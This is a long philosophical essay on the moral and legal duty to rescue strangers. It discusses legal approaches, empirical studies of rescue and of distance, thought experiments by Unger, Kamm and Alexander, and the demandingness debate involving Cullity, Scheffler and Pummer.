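Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that failing to rescue can itself count as harming. Part of his argument concerns what counts as a benefit. Giving a stranger $1,000 leaves her better off than she normally is, but pulling her out of a pond only returns her to the condition she was in before she fell. A passer-by who walks on therefore does more than withhold an extra benefit, because he leaves the child far below her normal condition when he could easily have prevented it. Feinberg thought that such an omission could be a cause of the harm.

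Feinberg's point about benefits is a good one, but it shows only that the child suffers a terrible loss, not that the passer-by harms her. His omission may count as a cause of her death, but usually only because he was supposed to help, so the fact that it is a cause cannot explain why he had a duty to help.

*Guilty Bystanders?* (1994), by Alison McIntyre, criticised Feinberg's approach at length, as Miller notes in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. McIntyre preferred to base the duty on what citizens owe one another. On such a view, the state can punish someone for not rescuing without claiming that he caused the harm, much as it punishes people for not paying tax.

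German law fits McIntyre's view better than Feinberg's. A parent who deliberately lets his child drown can be guilty of homicide, because the law makes him a guarantor of the child's safety. Heinrich (2025) writes in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*, a set of notes for law students, that breaking the general duty to help does not make a stranger a guarantor. The stranger is guilty of failing to help, which carries a maximum of one year in prison, but not of homicide. A legislature can therefore require rescue and still treat letting a stranger die as much less serious than killing her.

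Ernest Weinrib's argument for a legal duty to rescue also keeps the distinction between doing and allowing. *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) limits the duty to emergencies in which rescue is easy. This limit keeps it from becoming a general legal duty of charity. It also answers much of the worry about freedom, since an easy rescue barely interrupts the rescuer's own plans. Weinrib also thought that judges had made so many exceptions to the old rule against a general duty to rescue that the rule was weakening. Those exceptions are a reason to ask whether any principle still supports the rule, though judges could accept all of them and still not require anyone to rescue a complete stranger.

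### Liberty, vagueness and crowds

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks a passer-by has a moral duty to throw a rope to a drowning child, but that American law is generally right not to punish strangers who fail to rescue, because people should have some freedom to make the wrong choice. In his view, the law should override that freedom only when a wrong is serious enough. He considers failing to save much less serious than killing, because drowning a child makes the world worse, while letting her drown only fails to improve it.

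Freeman replies that if failing to improve the world were always the lesser wrong, it would be worse to steal the child's purse than to let her drown. That is absurd, and the law punishes theft. Moore could claim instead that killing is worse than letting die, which is much more plausible. But this supports only a lighter punishment for the passer-by than for a killer, and a $100 fine is already very light.

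A more practical worry is that a duty to rescue is vague. A bystander has seconds to weigh the victim's danger against his own, while a jury may spend days deciding whether he got it right. Heidi Malm, who has written critically about rescue laws, points out that even a rescue that seems easy can carry a small risk of great harm. A pond can have deep spots, and a drowning person may grab the rescuer. Courts could reduce the problem by punishing only people who plainly knew they could help safely, and Vermont fines only those who break its law wilfully. The law would then still cover a man who watched a toddler drown in knee-deep water, but few of the emergencies people actually meet.

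Crowds make prosecution harder, mainly because a prosecutor must prove what each person saw, knew and could safely have done. In April 2014 a man attacked a young woman on the Lille metro, and none of the other passengers came to her aid. Tian, in *Question écrite n° 60945*, a question to the French interior minister, reported that an investigation was under way into whether they had broken the rescue law. If thirty people watch and any one of them could have raised the alarm, prosecuting all thirty may seem excessive, and picking out two seems arbitrary. Selective prosecution is a weaker objection than the difficulty of proof, because speeding drivers who are caught cannot complain that others got away.

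A legal duty could also discourage some people from helping late. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, objects that people do not divide neatly into good and bad Samaritans. Suppose a woman hears an assault through a wall, does nothing, and feels ashamed the next morning. She can still go to the police and testify, but if the law had required her to act, she would be confessing to an offence and may decide to keep quiet. This is a serious objection to a duty to help victims of crime, because the police have to investigate crimes afterwards. It is a weaker objection to a duty to pull a child from a pond, because there is usually no culprit to catch and help the next morning is useless.

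### How often do people refuse?

Both sides of this debate tend to assume that people often fail to help. The American law professor David Hyman spent more than four years looking for evidence. He collected cases in which people had failed to rescue from news reports and other sources, and compared them with records of rescues from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about twenty other organisations that give awards for rescue or heroism. He published the results in the *Texas Law Review* in 2006. University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows* gives his yearly averages for the United States:

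- 1.7 failures to rescue
- 263 rescues in which the rescuer took a risk
- 1,003 rescues without such a risk, such as giving first aid

That is about 740 rescues for every failure. Hyman also found that about 100 people a year die trying to save someone else, six times the number who died from failures to rescue in a whole decade. He concluded that people do not need a law to make them rescue one another. *The Case for a Duty to Report* later used similar figures, a ratio of more than 800 to 1, to argue that rescue laws address a problem that does not exist.

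The ratio cannot support that much. Hyman says in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* that he was measuring the "provable frequency" of rescue and non-rescue. A grateful survivor may nominate a rescuer for an award, but if someone walks past a drowning child unseen, the death is recorded as an accident. The world knows about the 18 people who passed the injured girl in Foshan only because a camera was running. Many ordinary rescues go unrecorded too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. The figures also don't show how many people faced an easy rescue, so they can't be used to work out how often people refuse.

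Recorded failures to rescue are also too rare to show whether rescue laws work. When Hyman published his study, only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota had a general duty to rescue, and together they held a little over 2 per cent of the American population. At the national rate, the three states combined would have about one recorded failure every 25 years. Even if the laws prevented every failure, the effect would take generations to detect.

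Hyman's evidence makes it hard to believe that Americans routinely watch strangers drown because no law forbids it. But murder is also rare, and that doesn't make the law against it pointless. A state may want to punish a man for watching a toddler drown, even if the threat of punishment changes nobody's behaviour. Hyman's figures on rescuers who died suggest a different priority for saving lives. He proposes that schools teach pupils how to swim and when not to go in after someone.

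## Does it matter how near the victim is?

Rescue laws apply to people who come across an emergency, not to people who throw away a letter from a charity. Most people likewise condemn a passer-by who lets a child drown in front of him but hardly blame someone who ignores an appeal for a child dying abroad. Singer thought that distance could not justify this difference. Whether he was right matters for refugees as well as donors. Hartford (2021), in *Fellow Strangers*, points out that if nearness creates duties, the nearest countries have the strongest duty to take in refugees, though they may not be the best able to look after them. Refugees would then also have a reason to make dangerous journeys, since getting closer would strengthen their claim to help.

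### A leg or thirty lives

Peter Unger sharpened the puzzle in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) with two cases:

- **Vintage Sedan.** You have lovingly restored an old Mercedes, your one luxury. At a lonely country crossroads you find a man who has cut his leg badly on barbed wire while trespassing. He will live, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to hospital. His blood would soak the leather seats, and restoring them would cost over $5,000. You drive away.
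- **Envelope.** A letter arrives from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. You correctly understand from it that a cheque for $100 would save more than thirty children who will otherwise die soon. You throw the letter away.

People judge the driver harshly for not helping and are lenient about ignoring the letter, though the obvious considerations suggest that ignoring the letter is worse. Helping the man costs fifty times as much as the cheque, it saves a leg rather than thirty lives, and he was hurt through his own carelessness. Unger's price of about $3 a life is far too low, but the puzzle remains even at a more realistic $5,000, because a donor could still save a child for what the driver would spend to save a leg.

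Unger argued that distance, though the natural explanation, is not why people condemn the driver who refuses to help the wounded man but excuse someone who throws away the UNICEF letter. To show this, he swapped the distances. In one variant, the wounded man is ten miles away and calls the driver on a CB radio. In the other, the letter arrives while you are on holiday at a bungalow in a poor country, and some of the children a donation could save live just over the compound wall. Unger thought that people would still condemn the driver and excuse whoever threw away the letter.

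Unger proposed that people respond to how conspicuous the need is. A bleeding man grabs your attention, even if you only hear him over the radio, but a child behind a wall does not. When people's needs "aren't conspicuous to you", he wrote, our intuitive response is that your conduct is "quite all right". He thought this response had no moral weight, because a life is worth just as much when its loss is less conspicuous. He was equally suspicious of the feeling that a donation is futile because world poverty is so vast. Driving one man to hospital also leaves nearly all the world's suffering untouched, but it seems to solve the problem because his is the only suffering in view.

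The variants are less decisive than they look. Ten miles is a short drive, so the man on the radio is not very far away. The bungalow is a better test, but someone reading a standard charity letter may still picture children in general, even if she knows who is on the other side of the wall. Even without these problems, the variants would show only that distance makes no difference in these two stories.

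### Kamm's matched pair

In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Frances Kamm (2012) makes the usual question precise by asking whether our duty to help strangers is stronger when they are near than when they are far, just because they are near and with everything else equal. Comparing Vintage Sedan with Envelope cannot settle this, because the two cases differ in nearly everything. So Kamm constructed two others that were meant to differ only in distance. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes both in his lecture notes, *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*.

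In Near Alone, a traveller walks past a pond in a foreign country and is the only person who sees that many children are drowning in it. She can save one by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that triggers a rescue. In Far Alone, she is the only person who knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the country she is visiting. She can again save one by putting $500 into the machine.

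These odd details rule out other explanations. In both cases the price is the same, the rescue is certain to work, and nobody else can help. The traveller is a foreigner both times, so she owes the children nothing as a neighbour or fellow citizen. Most of the children will drown whatever she does, so she cannot feel in either case that she has solved the whole problem. The machinery does the work, so she never has to travel to the far pond. Kamm still thinks the traveller has a stronger obligation in Near Alone.

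Kamm needs only one such pair. Her opponents claim that distance in itself never matters, so one pair in which distance alone changes the duty would refute them, while even many pairs in which it changes nothing would not prove them right. That reasoning is fair, but it depends heavily on how well the pair is matched, and this pair is flawed because the traveller sees the near children but only knows about the far ones. Kamm recognised that the need might be more salient in the near case. She considered versions in which it was salient in both, and concluded that nearness still explained the intuition.

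Kamm also accepted that an intuition about distance needs a reason behind it. She started from the common view that people may give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. She suggested that someone who uses this freedom may also take on a duty to look after what is associated with her, including the area near her or her means of helping. She offered this only as a possibility, and it is hard to see how the argument would go. My freedom to care more about my own garden may explain why I should keep it safe for visitors, but it does not explain why a child in a foreign pond becomes my special concern when I happen to walk past.

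### When only the distance changes

In 2013 the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann published five experiments on whether distance affects how strongly people think someone is obliged to help. Earlier studies had not separated distance from other factors. A nearby victim is often a member of the same group, a rescuer on the spot can often help more effectively, and someone who sees a victim learns of the need more directly than someone who reads about it. Nagel and Waldmann varied distance while controlling for such factors and found that distance alone had no effect.

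Nagel and Waldmann also tested Kamm's own cases. As she had predicted, people rated the obligation as slightly stronger in Near Alone than in Far Alone. But the difference came from what Nagel and Waldmann call informational directness, meaning how directly the victim's suffering impinges on the person who could help. When they held directness constant, the difference disappeared. Failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, but they argued that their experiments had enough statistical power that they would probably have detected a real effect of distance.

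A later study did find an effect. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter*, ran two online experiments in the United States with 207 children aged five to nine and 194 adults. (Their abstract gives a total of 406, but the groups they analysed add up to 401.) Participants saw pictures of pairs of strangers who lived either within walking distance of each other or a plane journey apart. The strangers also either shared the same tastes in food, music and games or had different ones. The experimenter explained that people can help someone far away, for example by donating money. For each pair, participants then said whether one stranger would "have to" help if the other needed it. In a combined analysis of both experiments, Marshall and Wilks estimated these chances of a yes:

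| Participants | Strangers live near each other | Strangers live far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children | 64% | 50% |
| Older children | 29% | 6% |
| Adults | 8% | 2% |

Distance reduced the odds of a yes answer by a little under half among younger children, about 85 per cent among older children and nearly 80 per cent among adults. These relative effects are large, but the combined analysis was exploratory. The pattern did not depend on whether the strangers had similar tastes, so similarity does not seem to explain it.

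The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where more than nine in ten adults said that a person would not have to help even a stranger who lived nearby, although nearly everyone says that one must save the child in the pond. This is probably because the question mentioned only someone who "needed help", which would include minor favours such as moving a sofa. The study is therefore weak evidence about rescue from death. It also did not control for informational directness, as Marshall and Wilks acknowledge, and participants may have assumed that helping a neighbour is easier. Its results are compatible with those of Nagel and Waldmann.

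The children's reasons in the second experiment are more revealing than the percentages. Those who said yes often mentioned need, such as "she might have broken her leg". Of the 199 reasons for saying no that fitted one of the researchers' categories, 91 were that nobody has to help anybody, and only 35 mentioned physical distance. The older children seem to have learned mainly that helping is optional, and only partly that it is optional when the person in need is far away.

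Group membership also made a difference in Marshall and Wilks's second experiment, which divided the strangers into two invented groups. Across all ages, the estimated chance of saying that someone had to help was 32 per cent when both strangers belonged to the same group and 13 per cent when they did not. This makes studies that compare neighbours with foreigners hard to interpret, because foreigners are usually both farther away and members of another group. Jonathan Baron and Joan Miller, for instance, asked American and Indian students about donating bone marrow. Students from both countries felt less responsible for a stranger on the other side of the world than for one in their own town, though the Indian students felt more responsible overall.

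A student project described in Bauer's *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (2025) comes a little closer to separating the two factors. Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel asked 630 people whether they would give a kidney, or a third of their income for two years, to save a child. People were about as willing when the child lived elsewhere in their federal state as when she lived in their own neighbourhood, but less willing when she lived in a distant poor country. The project thus detected no effect of distance within the state, and the lower willingness to help abroad may reflect the change of country as well as the much greater distance. But people were reporting what they would do, and someone can refuse to give a foreigner a kidney without thinking she has less of a duty to a foreigner than to a neighbour.

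### What a survey can settle

No survey can establish what people owe to strangers. Even if everyone thought that nearby children had a stronger claim to help, Singer could call this a common prejudice, though he would need an argument to show that it was one. Everyone might also be overlooking a real duty if nobody thought so.

Surveys can still damage an argument that relies on a claim about why people judge as they do, and Butterfill points out that Kamm's argument does. She first claims that nearness, not salience, explains our intuition about her two cases, and then looks for a reason why nearness should matter. If the intuition is really a response to directness, that reason has nothing to explain. Kamm could reply that she trusts her own careful judgement more than an average of quick ratings, which might conceal a minority who do respond to distance. But then her cases don't support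 her view for readers who have a different intuition, or who share hers because they imagine seeing the near children.

Butterfill thinks the experiments matter much less for Singer, who needs only the claim that *something* morally irrelevant affects our judgements. That could be informational directness just as well as distance. Unger's explanation also fits the results fairly well, since a need we learn about directly is usually conspicuous. But the experiments don't show that directness is morally irrelevant, and perhaps meeting someone in trouble does change what we owe her.

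### What usually comes with being near

David Miller agrees that physical distance has no moral significance in itself, but argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that it matters because of what normally comes with it. Anyone who can easily save a life has some reason to do so, wherever the victim is, but Miller thinks being close can turn this reason into a duty that others may enforce.

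Nearness usually brings unique dependence. A rescuer has to notice the danger and act quickly, which normally means being close by, so the victim may have nobody else to turn to. Miller gives his own counterexample, in which a drone operator sees someone in danger through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. The victim depends entirely on the operator, who may be very far away.

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a more vivid case in *More Drowning Children*. A surgeon in another country is operating on a patient in China by controlling a robot. The only conscious person in the room is a medical student, who starts to choke. The robot can clear the student's airway, but resetting it afterwards will delay the operation by five minutes and make the surgeon late for lunch. Clearly the surgeon must help. Someone might say that she is in a sense present in China through the robot,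 so Alexander adds a case without one. You are alone at night in New York, talking by video link to two people in Dublin, when one begins to choke. The other doesn't know what to do, and you could talk her through it. It would be appalling to go home because you were cold instead of helping.

These cases refute the view that a duty of rescue requires physical nearness, but Miller need not hold that view. He allows that dependence or an encounter at a distance might sometimes create the duty, and that we might extend it more widely if drone rescues became common. He is less impressed by Kamm's suggestion to redefine distance to include how near one's means of rescue are. She imagines people with arms that can reach from one side of India to the other. Miller replies that such arms would change our whole understanding of what people can do, so the case is a poor guide to the duties we have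 now.

Nearness also tends to produce a personal encounter. The rescuer recognises someone who needs help, the victim recognises someone who can give it, and often they exchange a look or a few words. Directness may therefore matter morally, because turning away from a person who is looking at you seems to treat *her* badly. But Miller admits that a victim may be unconscious, and a rescuer surely can't leave her to die for that reason. Likewise, a toddler face down in the pond may never know that anyone is there. Miller also wonders whether encounters over the internet matter in the same way as meetings face to face. Alexander's video link suggests that some do.

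Miller's remaining reason is personal space. We claim some authority over the area around our bodies, and object when a stranger stands too close. Miller thinks we should therefore accept some responsibility for what happens there, first by not leaving hazards for other people and then by helping anyone who comes to harm. Unlike the other two, this reason would make nearness necessary for the duty. However, a lone swimmer on a beach may have a duty to save someone fifty or a hundred yards out, and nobody's personal space is that large.

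Miller answers that personal space can expand. A woman whose stalker keeps his distance can demand that he get out of her sight, so her claims reach as far as she can see. Perhaps an emergency expands personal space in a similar way. But the woman has a claim because the stalker is doing something to her, and it doesn't follow that she is responsible for whatever happens within view. And if the urgency of the danger extends the rescuer's space to the drowning swimmer, urgency seems to explain the duty better than space does.

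Miller objects that a duty to prevent terrible harm, near or far, whenever we can do so with a modest sacrifice could severely limit people's freedom, while a duty confined to chance encounters would not. This is a reason to limit how much people must do, but not obviously a reason to restrict the duty to people nearby. A yearly cap on what each person must give up would also protect freedom, and it would apply regardless of where the victims lived.

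Alexander offers another explanation of why nearness matters, by imagining people agreeing on rules before they know who they will be. They would want everyone with money to pay a little into a common fund for people in desperate need. For emergencies too urgent for the fund, they would appoint whoever was closest, as a police force sends the nearest officer. Nearness would then determine who must act, but it wouldn't make anyone more worth saving. This explains the pond well and fits the robot surgeon if "closest" means best placed to help in time. But rich people still have no excuse for ignoring distant poverty, since the same agreement includes the fund. Alexander himself thinks giving to the distant poor is virtuous but not obligatory, because no such fund exists.

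### Wrong and blameworthy

If only people near the victim have a duty to rescue, one can avoid the duty by staying away. In Miller's view, a rescuer who has come upon a victim cannot cancel the duty by walking out of earshot, but nobody has to go where rescues are likely to be needed. Miller calls someone who carefully avoids such places "something of a moral louse", but holds that this person breaches no duty to the people he might have saved.

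Alexander imagines two people who each earn $200,000 a year. Alice lives in a gated American community with no poor people nearby. Bob lives in Zimbabwe and walks to work past people begging for help. He pays for his closest school friend's treatment but lets several others die of easily cured diseases. Alice would do even less in his place. If nearness determines what people owe, Bob fails in many duties and Alice in none, although he is, if anything, more generous than she is.

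Hartford suggests that we should separate what is wrong from what deserves blame. If the leaders of a cult manipulate its members into believing that they ought to poison their own children, what the parents do is terrible, but we blame them less than we would blame other people for the same act. On the kind of theory Hartford favours, blame depends on how much concern for others a person's conduct reveals. Deleting an email that asks for $50 to save a child in Yemen may be just as wrong as leaving a man bleeding at a crossroads. On this view, though, it deserves less blame, because plenty of kind people delete such emails, while leaving the man requires a much more striking indifference.

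This proposal explains the original puzzle without supposing that distant lives count for less. It also provides a reply to wealthy people in poor countries who say they are no worse than wealthy people elsewhere. Their neglect might be no more wrong, but it can still reveal less concern, because they have to ignore people they see every day. The comparison between Alice and Bob shows that such evidence can mislead, since Bob's failures are easier to see but in the story Alice cares less. And a person who reads Unger's letter, believes every word and throws it away can't easily claim that she didn't notice the need.

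## How much must a rescuer give up when there is always another child?

Suppose someone answers Unger's letter with a cheque, and a month later another letter arrives about other children. Singer's argument applies to her again, because these children need help as badly as the first and the second cheque costs her no more. In *The Life You Can Save* he warns readers who have just given $200 not to celebrate with champagne or a film, since the money they would spend on it, together with a few other savings, would save another child. By his argument, they must keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life, such as an adequate education for their own children.

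The demandingness objection is the complaint that a moral view requires too much of people. It was originally aimed at act-utilitarianism, the view that each of our acts must do as much good as possible (Cullity 2009, *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*). But it also raises a problem for anyone who accepts an ordinary duty of rescue. One rescue may ruin a suit, which is a small loss compared with a life. If there is a child in the pond every morning, the same duty could require the rescuer to give up a whole salary.

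### Lisa and the ponds

Timmerman imagines Unlucky Lisa to see what people would say about the pond if they did not assume that it would happen only once. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and they will stop only when she appears at the bank in person. The bank will not refund her, and if her account is overdrawn it will seize her belongings. The bank is across the street from her work, but on the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Each rescue takes about five minutes, so in an hour she can save twelve children at a cost of $2,400. Once she enters the bank, all the children still in the water will drown. Nobody else is there to help, and the same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

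Under the strong principle, Lisa must keep rescuing children until she has lost her house, her car, her books and her art. Perhaps she may stop while she can still keep a studio flat and a healthy diet. People might accept such a loss if it happened only once. But under the principle she could never rebuild her life, because each day's wages could save more children.

Timmerman claims that common sense allows Lisa, on at least one day in her remaining 80 years, to reach the bank early enough to enjoy something like a trip to the theatre. One such exception would refute the strong principle, which allows none. If she earns $200 a day more than she needs to live on, the principle requires her to save a child every day, or about 29,200 in 80 years. Timmerman needs to claim only that she is allowed to save only 29,199. He is inclined to think that she must save a great many children, but significantly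 fewer than the principle requires.

His claim is hard to deny when described this way, but it is less comfortable when we think about the last child, who drowns because Lisa wanted to see a play. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the dispute is about which should guide our judgement.

Timmerman expects some readers to insist that Lisa must save every child she can, and he accepts that an impartial consequentialist will say so. But Singer also meant his argument for non-consequentialists, and those who would let Lisa go to the theatre lack the belief it depends on. Other readers may say that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Timmerman replies that our judgement about the pond would then be unreliable too, and could not support Singer's principle.

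This second reply is too quick. We have more reason to distrust the judgement about Lisa, because it suits anyone who would like to keep some money, while the judgement about the pond goes slightly against the interests of the person making it. Timmerman himself notes that Singer trusts intuitions about abstract principles, and so may not need the pond as evidence.

Logins (2016), in *Save the children!*, also challenges the argument and calls the common-sense intuitions behind it "putative". The word is fair, since Timmerman cites no survey of what people think about Lisa. Timmerman replies in *Save (some of) the Children* (2018) that Logins's criticisms fail and that one rests on a common misunderstanding of Singer's argument.

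### Two ways of counting the cost

Garrett Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) distinguishes two ways of deciding when a rescuer has done enough. Brand-Ballard explains them in a review with the same title. Under an iterative approach, the rescuer treats each new victim as the first and considers only whether this rescue requires too great a sacrifice. Under an aggregative approach, she considers whether her sacrifices are too great when added together.

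The teacher described earlier has £30,000 a year, £10,000 more than she needs to live and work. Suppose each rescue costs her £200, and a loss of more than £6,000 in a year would excuse her from saving a stranger.

| Rescue | Cost of this rescue | Total this year | Iterative approach | Aggregative approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | £200 | £200 | Must help | Must help |
| 30th | £200 | £6,000 | Must help | Must help |
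| 31st | £200 | £6,200 | Must help | May refuse |
| 50th | £200 | £10,000 | Must help | May refuse |

On the iterative approach, the fiftieth rescue uses up her spare money, and she must then start giving from the £20,000 she lives on. She may stop only when she is so poor that losing another £200 would be as bad for her as losing more than £6,000 would have been at the start. On the aggregative approach, she may stop after thirty rescues, at least twenty fewer a year than the iterative approach requires, and keep £4,000 for her cello lessons and visits to her brother.

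Cullity gave a strong argument for the iterative approach, perverse as that approach may look. A kind person's reason to save someone is that the other person needs help. If the teacher refuses to save the thirty-first child, she has to explain why she is not being callous towards *him*, and it is hard to see how having saved thirty others could explain that. For the same reason, it is odd to let twenty years of treating refugees excuse a doctor who leaves a child to drown.

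According to Koltonski in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, this argument implies that the teacher must keep contributing until there are no more lives to save, or until the next contribution would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse her. Cullity called this the Extreme Demand, and thought it would leave people almost no time or money for their own fulfilment.

One difficulty with the aggregative approach is deciding over what period to add up the sacrifices. If Lisa may count everything she has ever lost, one morning of heavy losses could free her from having to rescue anyone for the next 80 years. If the count restarts every day, she may lose all her wages before she reaches the limit. A yearly total is a sensible compromise, but nothing about the duty to rescue makes a year the right period.

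### What are people saved for?

Cullity nevertheless rejected the Extreme Demand, because he thought it undermined our reasons for helping people. Those reasons go well beyond keeping people alive. It would be wrong, for example, to refuse a small effort that would reunite a long-parted family. But we cannot have a duty to help someone get what it would be wrong for them to have, so we should not help a gangster fix his jammed gun.

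According to the Extreme Demand, it is wrong to spend much of one's life on family, friends or music while there are strangers to save. If so, nobody has a duty to reunite a separated family, a conclusion Cullity thought absurd. It would even be puzzling why anyone should save a drowning man, since one reason to save him is that he can return to friendships and projects that, on this view, he ought largely to give up.

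Brand-Ballard finds this argument ingenious but unconvincing. The gangster's aim is wrong in itself, while a musician's aim is wrong, if at all, only because she neglects something more urgent. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, some of them yours and the rest stolen. Your interest in your own diamonds still gives a passer-by some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft gives him a stronger reason not to. Likewise, a drowning man's friendships still give us a reason to save him, and leaving him in the water would not help anyone needier. At most, the Extreme Demand implies that if we can save only one of two people, we should save the more altruistic one. This is a good reply, and it makes Cullity's case for the iterative approach look stronger than his case against it.

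Cullity thought it reasonable to have a policy of helping that leaves room for the goods that other people ought to help us keep, such as friendships and serious projects. His defense of this limit does not depend on telling the next victim how many others one has saved. He imagined a "nightmare scenario" in which a person keeps meeting people whose lives she could save with little sacrifice. He suggested that she might spend her mornings saving them and her afternoons having a life of her own. A summary of his chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes his view as "not puritanical" but still demanding, because it rules out some personal spending. Under this view, the teacher could probably keep her cello lessons but would probably have to give up taking taxis.

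### A permission to favour oneself

Samuel Scheffler proposed a more direct limit in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), arguing that people may give their own interests more weight than those interests have from an impartial point of view. This explains why nobody has to give up both legs to save a stranger from a broken finger. It is less helpful when someone faces one rescue after another, each requiring only a small sacrifice.

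Suppose that a child's death counts as 10,000, the teacher's loss of £200 counts as 1, and she may multiply her own losses by 100 when she weighs them against the child's death. For the first rescue, her loss counts as 100 against 10,000 for the child, so she must help. If the next £200 matters about as much to her, she must help again. She may stop only when she is so poor that losing another £200 would hurt her a hundred times as much as it did at the start.

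Adding up the rescuer's losses does not limit what she must give if we also add up the children's losses, because both totals grow together. We get a limit only if we add up everything she has given but consider the children one at a time. A permission to favour oneself does not explain why we may count her losses and theirs differently.

Pummer points out in *Whether and Where to Give* that on Scheffler's view people must make even the largest sacrifice if it does enough good. If the teacher's own death also counts as 10,000, she would have to die to save more than a hundred children. Koltonski reports the philosopher Brian Berkey's more general version of this point, that a moral principle may let people favour themselves and still demand far more of them than most people expect in a world with so much need.

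### Perhaps morality is this demanding

Singer and Shelly Kagan deny that a moral theory is false just because it is very demanding. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argued that nobody has adequately justified the ordinary belief that we may often do less good than we could. If he is right, a very demanding morality may be true. Our dislike of it would be weak evidence against it, since people who benefited from slavery would also have found its abolition demanding.

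Elizabeth Ashford, whom Koltonski quotes, thinks that extreme demands are an appropriate response to the current state of the world. In a world with very little poverty, the same principles would require very little. Building on this idea, Koltonski accepts that people are entitled to live their own lives, but denies that this limits the duty to aid. He thinks it instead gives well-off people a complaint against the institutions that leave so many others in desperate need, because the resulting duty crowds out everything else they care about.

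This is an odd entitlement, since the teacher may never be able to use it. But Koltonski is right to ask whom the teacher's complaint is against. The next child in the pond did nothing to take away her evenings, and it is hard to see why that child should die because institutions have failed.

Others doubt that duty is the right idea. Lichtenberg's *Oughts and Cans* challenges the view that if people cannot live up to morality's demands, the fault is theirs rather than a flaw in morality. She holds that reducing global poverty is morally imperative, but that the language of obligation may not suit individuals' responsibilities for it. She looks to institutions to change the circumstances. Susan Wolf has defended another possibility, that morality may be extremely demanding but it can be rational to live one's own life anyway.

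Kagan and Singer have a good answer to anyone who rejects their conclusion only because it is unwelcome, but that answer gives no reason to think that a duty to make one small sacrifice is also a duty to make thousands. For that, they need either consequentialism or something like Cullity's argument that each victim's need should count as if it were the first.

### Free to refuse, but not to help badly

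Someone who is free to refuse a sacrifice may still be wrong to make it and then save fewer people than she could. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017. Two children will die unless you sacrifice your arms, and by doing so you can save either one or both. Surely you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. But if saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems that you ought to save neither rather than just one. Horton found this hard to believe, because if a person dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, morality should not discourage her from doing so.

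Horton argues that anyone willing to give up her arms to save one child cannot use their loss as an excuse for not saving both, so she ought to save both. If she is not going to do that, she ought to save one. Pummer sees two difficulties. First, everyone who makes a sacrifice for others is willing to make it, so on this view none of them does more than duty requires. Second, if two people both keep their arms, the one who was willing to give them up does wrong while the one who was never willing does not, even though being mean should not reduce what a person is required to do.

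Pummer himself rejects the step from the first two claims to the third. Suppose you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child from losing a foot. You may press neither. Pressing the first is wrong, because you could save the foot as well with no more harm to yourself. Yet it would be absurd to say that you must let the hundred die if you are not going to press the second button. Pummer concludes that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best.

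Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that the rescuer's permission to refuse protects her interest in keeping her arms. Once she has decided to give them up, she must save both children, because no other interest of hers at stake can excuse her from saving the second.

The same reasoning applies to money. In a commonly cited comparison, Pummer says that $40,000 can train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in 2,000 people in Africa. He argues that a donor may be free to keep a large sum, but acts wrongly if she gives it to a charity that does much less good than another she could support at no greater cost to herself.

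Jeff McMahan finds it hard to believe that the donor who does some good could be the only person who has done wrong. Pummer answers that the donor is the only one who made the sacrifice and then refused to do far more good with it. McMahan adds that a philanthropist who cares more about dogs than people would lose something extra by helping people instead. Pummer replies that a small extra loss is not enough of an excuse. If you could save one person by losing an arm, or a hundred by losing an arm and getting a mild sore throat, it would still be wrong to save just the one.

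So a limit on how much the teacher must sacrifice would not let her choose how many children her gift saves. If she gives £6,000 that could save thirty children, she may not use it to save only three just because she was allowed to keep it. Pummer accepts that people who have already made very large sacrifices for others might not have to make even a small further one. But he thinks the vast majority of affluent people are nowhere near that point.

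### A cabin downstream

A limit would be easier to defend if the people who need rescuing had reason to agree to it. Scott Alexander tries to find such a limit in *More Drowning Children*. He imagines that you inherit a cabin downstream from a vast city, and about once an hour a child who has fallen into the city's waterways floats past, drowning. When your house burns down, you have to live in the cabin for a few months. You rescue one child a day and ignore the others, which raises each child's chance of survival from nothing to 1 in 24. Years later, back in your home town, you see a single child drowning. Saving her would require ten times the sacrifice of any rescue at the cabin. Alexander thinks most people would excuse you for ignoring the thirty-seventh child at the cabin, but not for ignoring this one.

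Alexander has an unflattering explanation for this leniency. The first rescue makes you a hero, but by the thirty-seventh the pride and praise have worn off, and people can imagine giving up at that point themselves. He doubts the reason is that the rescues would ruin your life. Demanding dozens of rescues a day would still seem harsh if they took only a few hours, and we do not excuse parents for neglecting their children even when looking after them is ruinous. He does not think his own explanation justifies the leniency, because people who based their rules on it would be trying to look good, regardless of what happened to the children.

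To justify a limit, Alexander returns to his imagined agreement among people who do not yet know who they will be. Its emergency rule says that the nearest person must help, but nobody would intend that rule to put an extraordinary burden on whoever owns the cabin. The common fund would pay for a lifeguard or compensate the owner for her time. Since there is no such fund, Alexander concludes that she need not save every child. He still thinks you should probably save the child in your home town, partly because you would expect someone else to save your child.

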